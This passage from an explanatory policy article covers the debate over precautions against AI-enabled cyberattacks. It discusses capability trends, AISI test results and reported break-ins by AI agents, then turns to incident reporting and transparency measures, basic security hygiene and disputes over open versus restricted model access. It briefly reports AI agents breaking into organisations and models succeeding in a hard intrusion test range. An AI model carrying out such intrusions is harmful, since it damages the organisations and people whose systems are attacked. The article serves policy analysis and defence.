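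The objection that trends have no limit is harder to answer. One can set a limit by looking only a year or two ahead and asking which defences would take that long to build. But that horizon is a matter of judgement, and AISI's own estimates give figures that differ by a factor of four after two years.

The demand for observed harm is also less of an obstacle to precautions than it was. In early 2025, a government could truthfully say that nobody had reported AI agents breaking into organisations. By late 2026 such break-ins had been reported, so evidence of attacks now supports some of the same precautions as the tests. The remaining debate is about how much harm these attacks add, and about capabilities that have so far appeared only in tests. For example, models broke into AISI's hardest range in the autumn, but nobody has reported an unattended attack on a well-secured company network.

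### Measures both sides accept

Both sides want better information about how attackers use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a "striking dearth of knowledge" and note that public databases of AI incidents rely on what journalists choose to cover. They call for research funding, monitoring of AI use and transparency from developers. They think transparency helps whichever view of AI turns out to be right.

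Casper and colleagues list 15 measures for producing evidence, including:

- prompt reporting of serious incidents
- regular reports on how people are using a released model
- risk assessments by independent experts
- legal protection for whistleblowers

In February 2025, the EU was the only one of the seven jurisdictions examined that had enacted incident reporting rules, though Brazil had proposed some. The UK had adopted only one of the 15 measures, a public institute for AI safety. A year later, the *International AI Safety Report* noted that several jurisdictions had since developed transparency and incident reporting frameworks, but that it was too early to judge their usefulness.

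Companies fear that what they report under such rules will lead to lawsuits or stricter regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that this sometimes happens, but argue that if a government acts because of new information, the reporting has served its purpose. A detailed public report of a cyberattack can also help other attackers. Developers can reduce this risk by giving the full report to the authorities and publishing a redacted version, as the paper proposes.

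The other area of agreement is ordinary security. In April 2026, Google's Joyce spoke of "a very big sense of urgency to patch very quickly". Koch similarly advises companies to protect administrators' accounts with phishing-resistant login methods, check how the help desk resets passwords, track how long fixes take to install, and practise restoring systems from backups. This advice applies whether the next attacker is a person or an agent, and much of it would have been worth following before language models existed.

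The two sides still disagree about access to the models. Narayanan and Kapoor generally favour making powerful AI widely available so that defenders can use it, and warn that limiting it would concentrate power in a few companies. Some developers already restrict certain models to organisations they have vetted. A few months of restricted access may give defenders enough time to fix the flaws a new model can find, but only if they know which flaws those are and get the fixes installed before attackers obtain a similar model.
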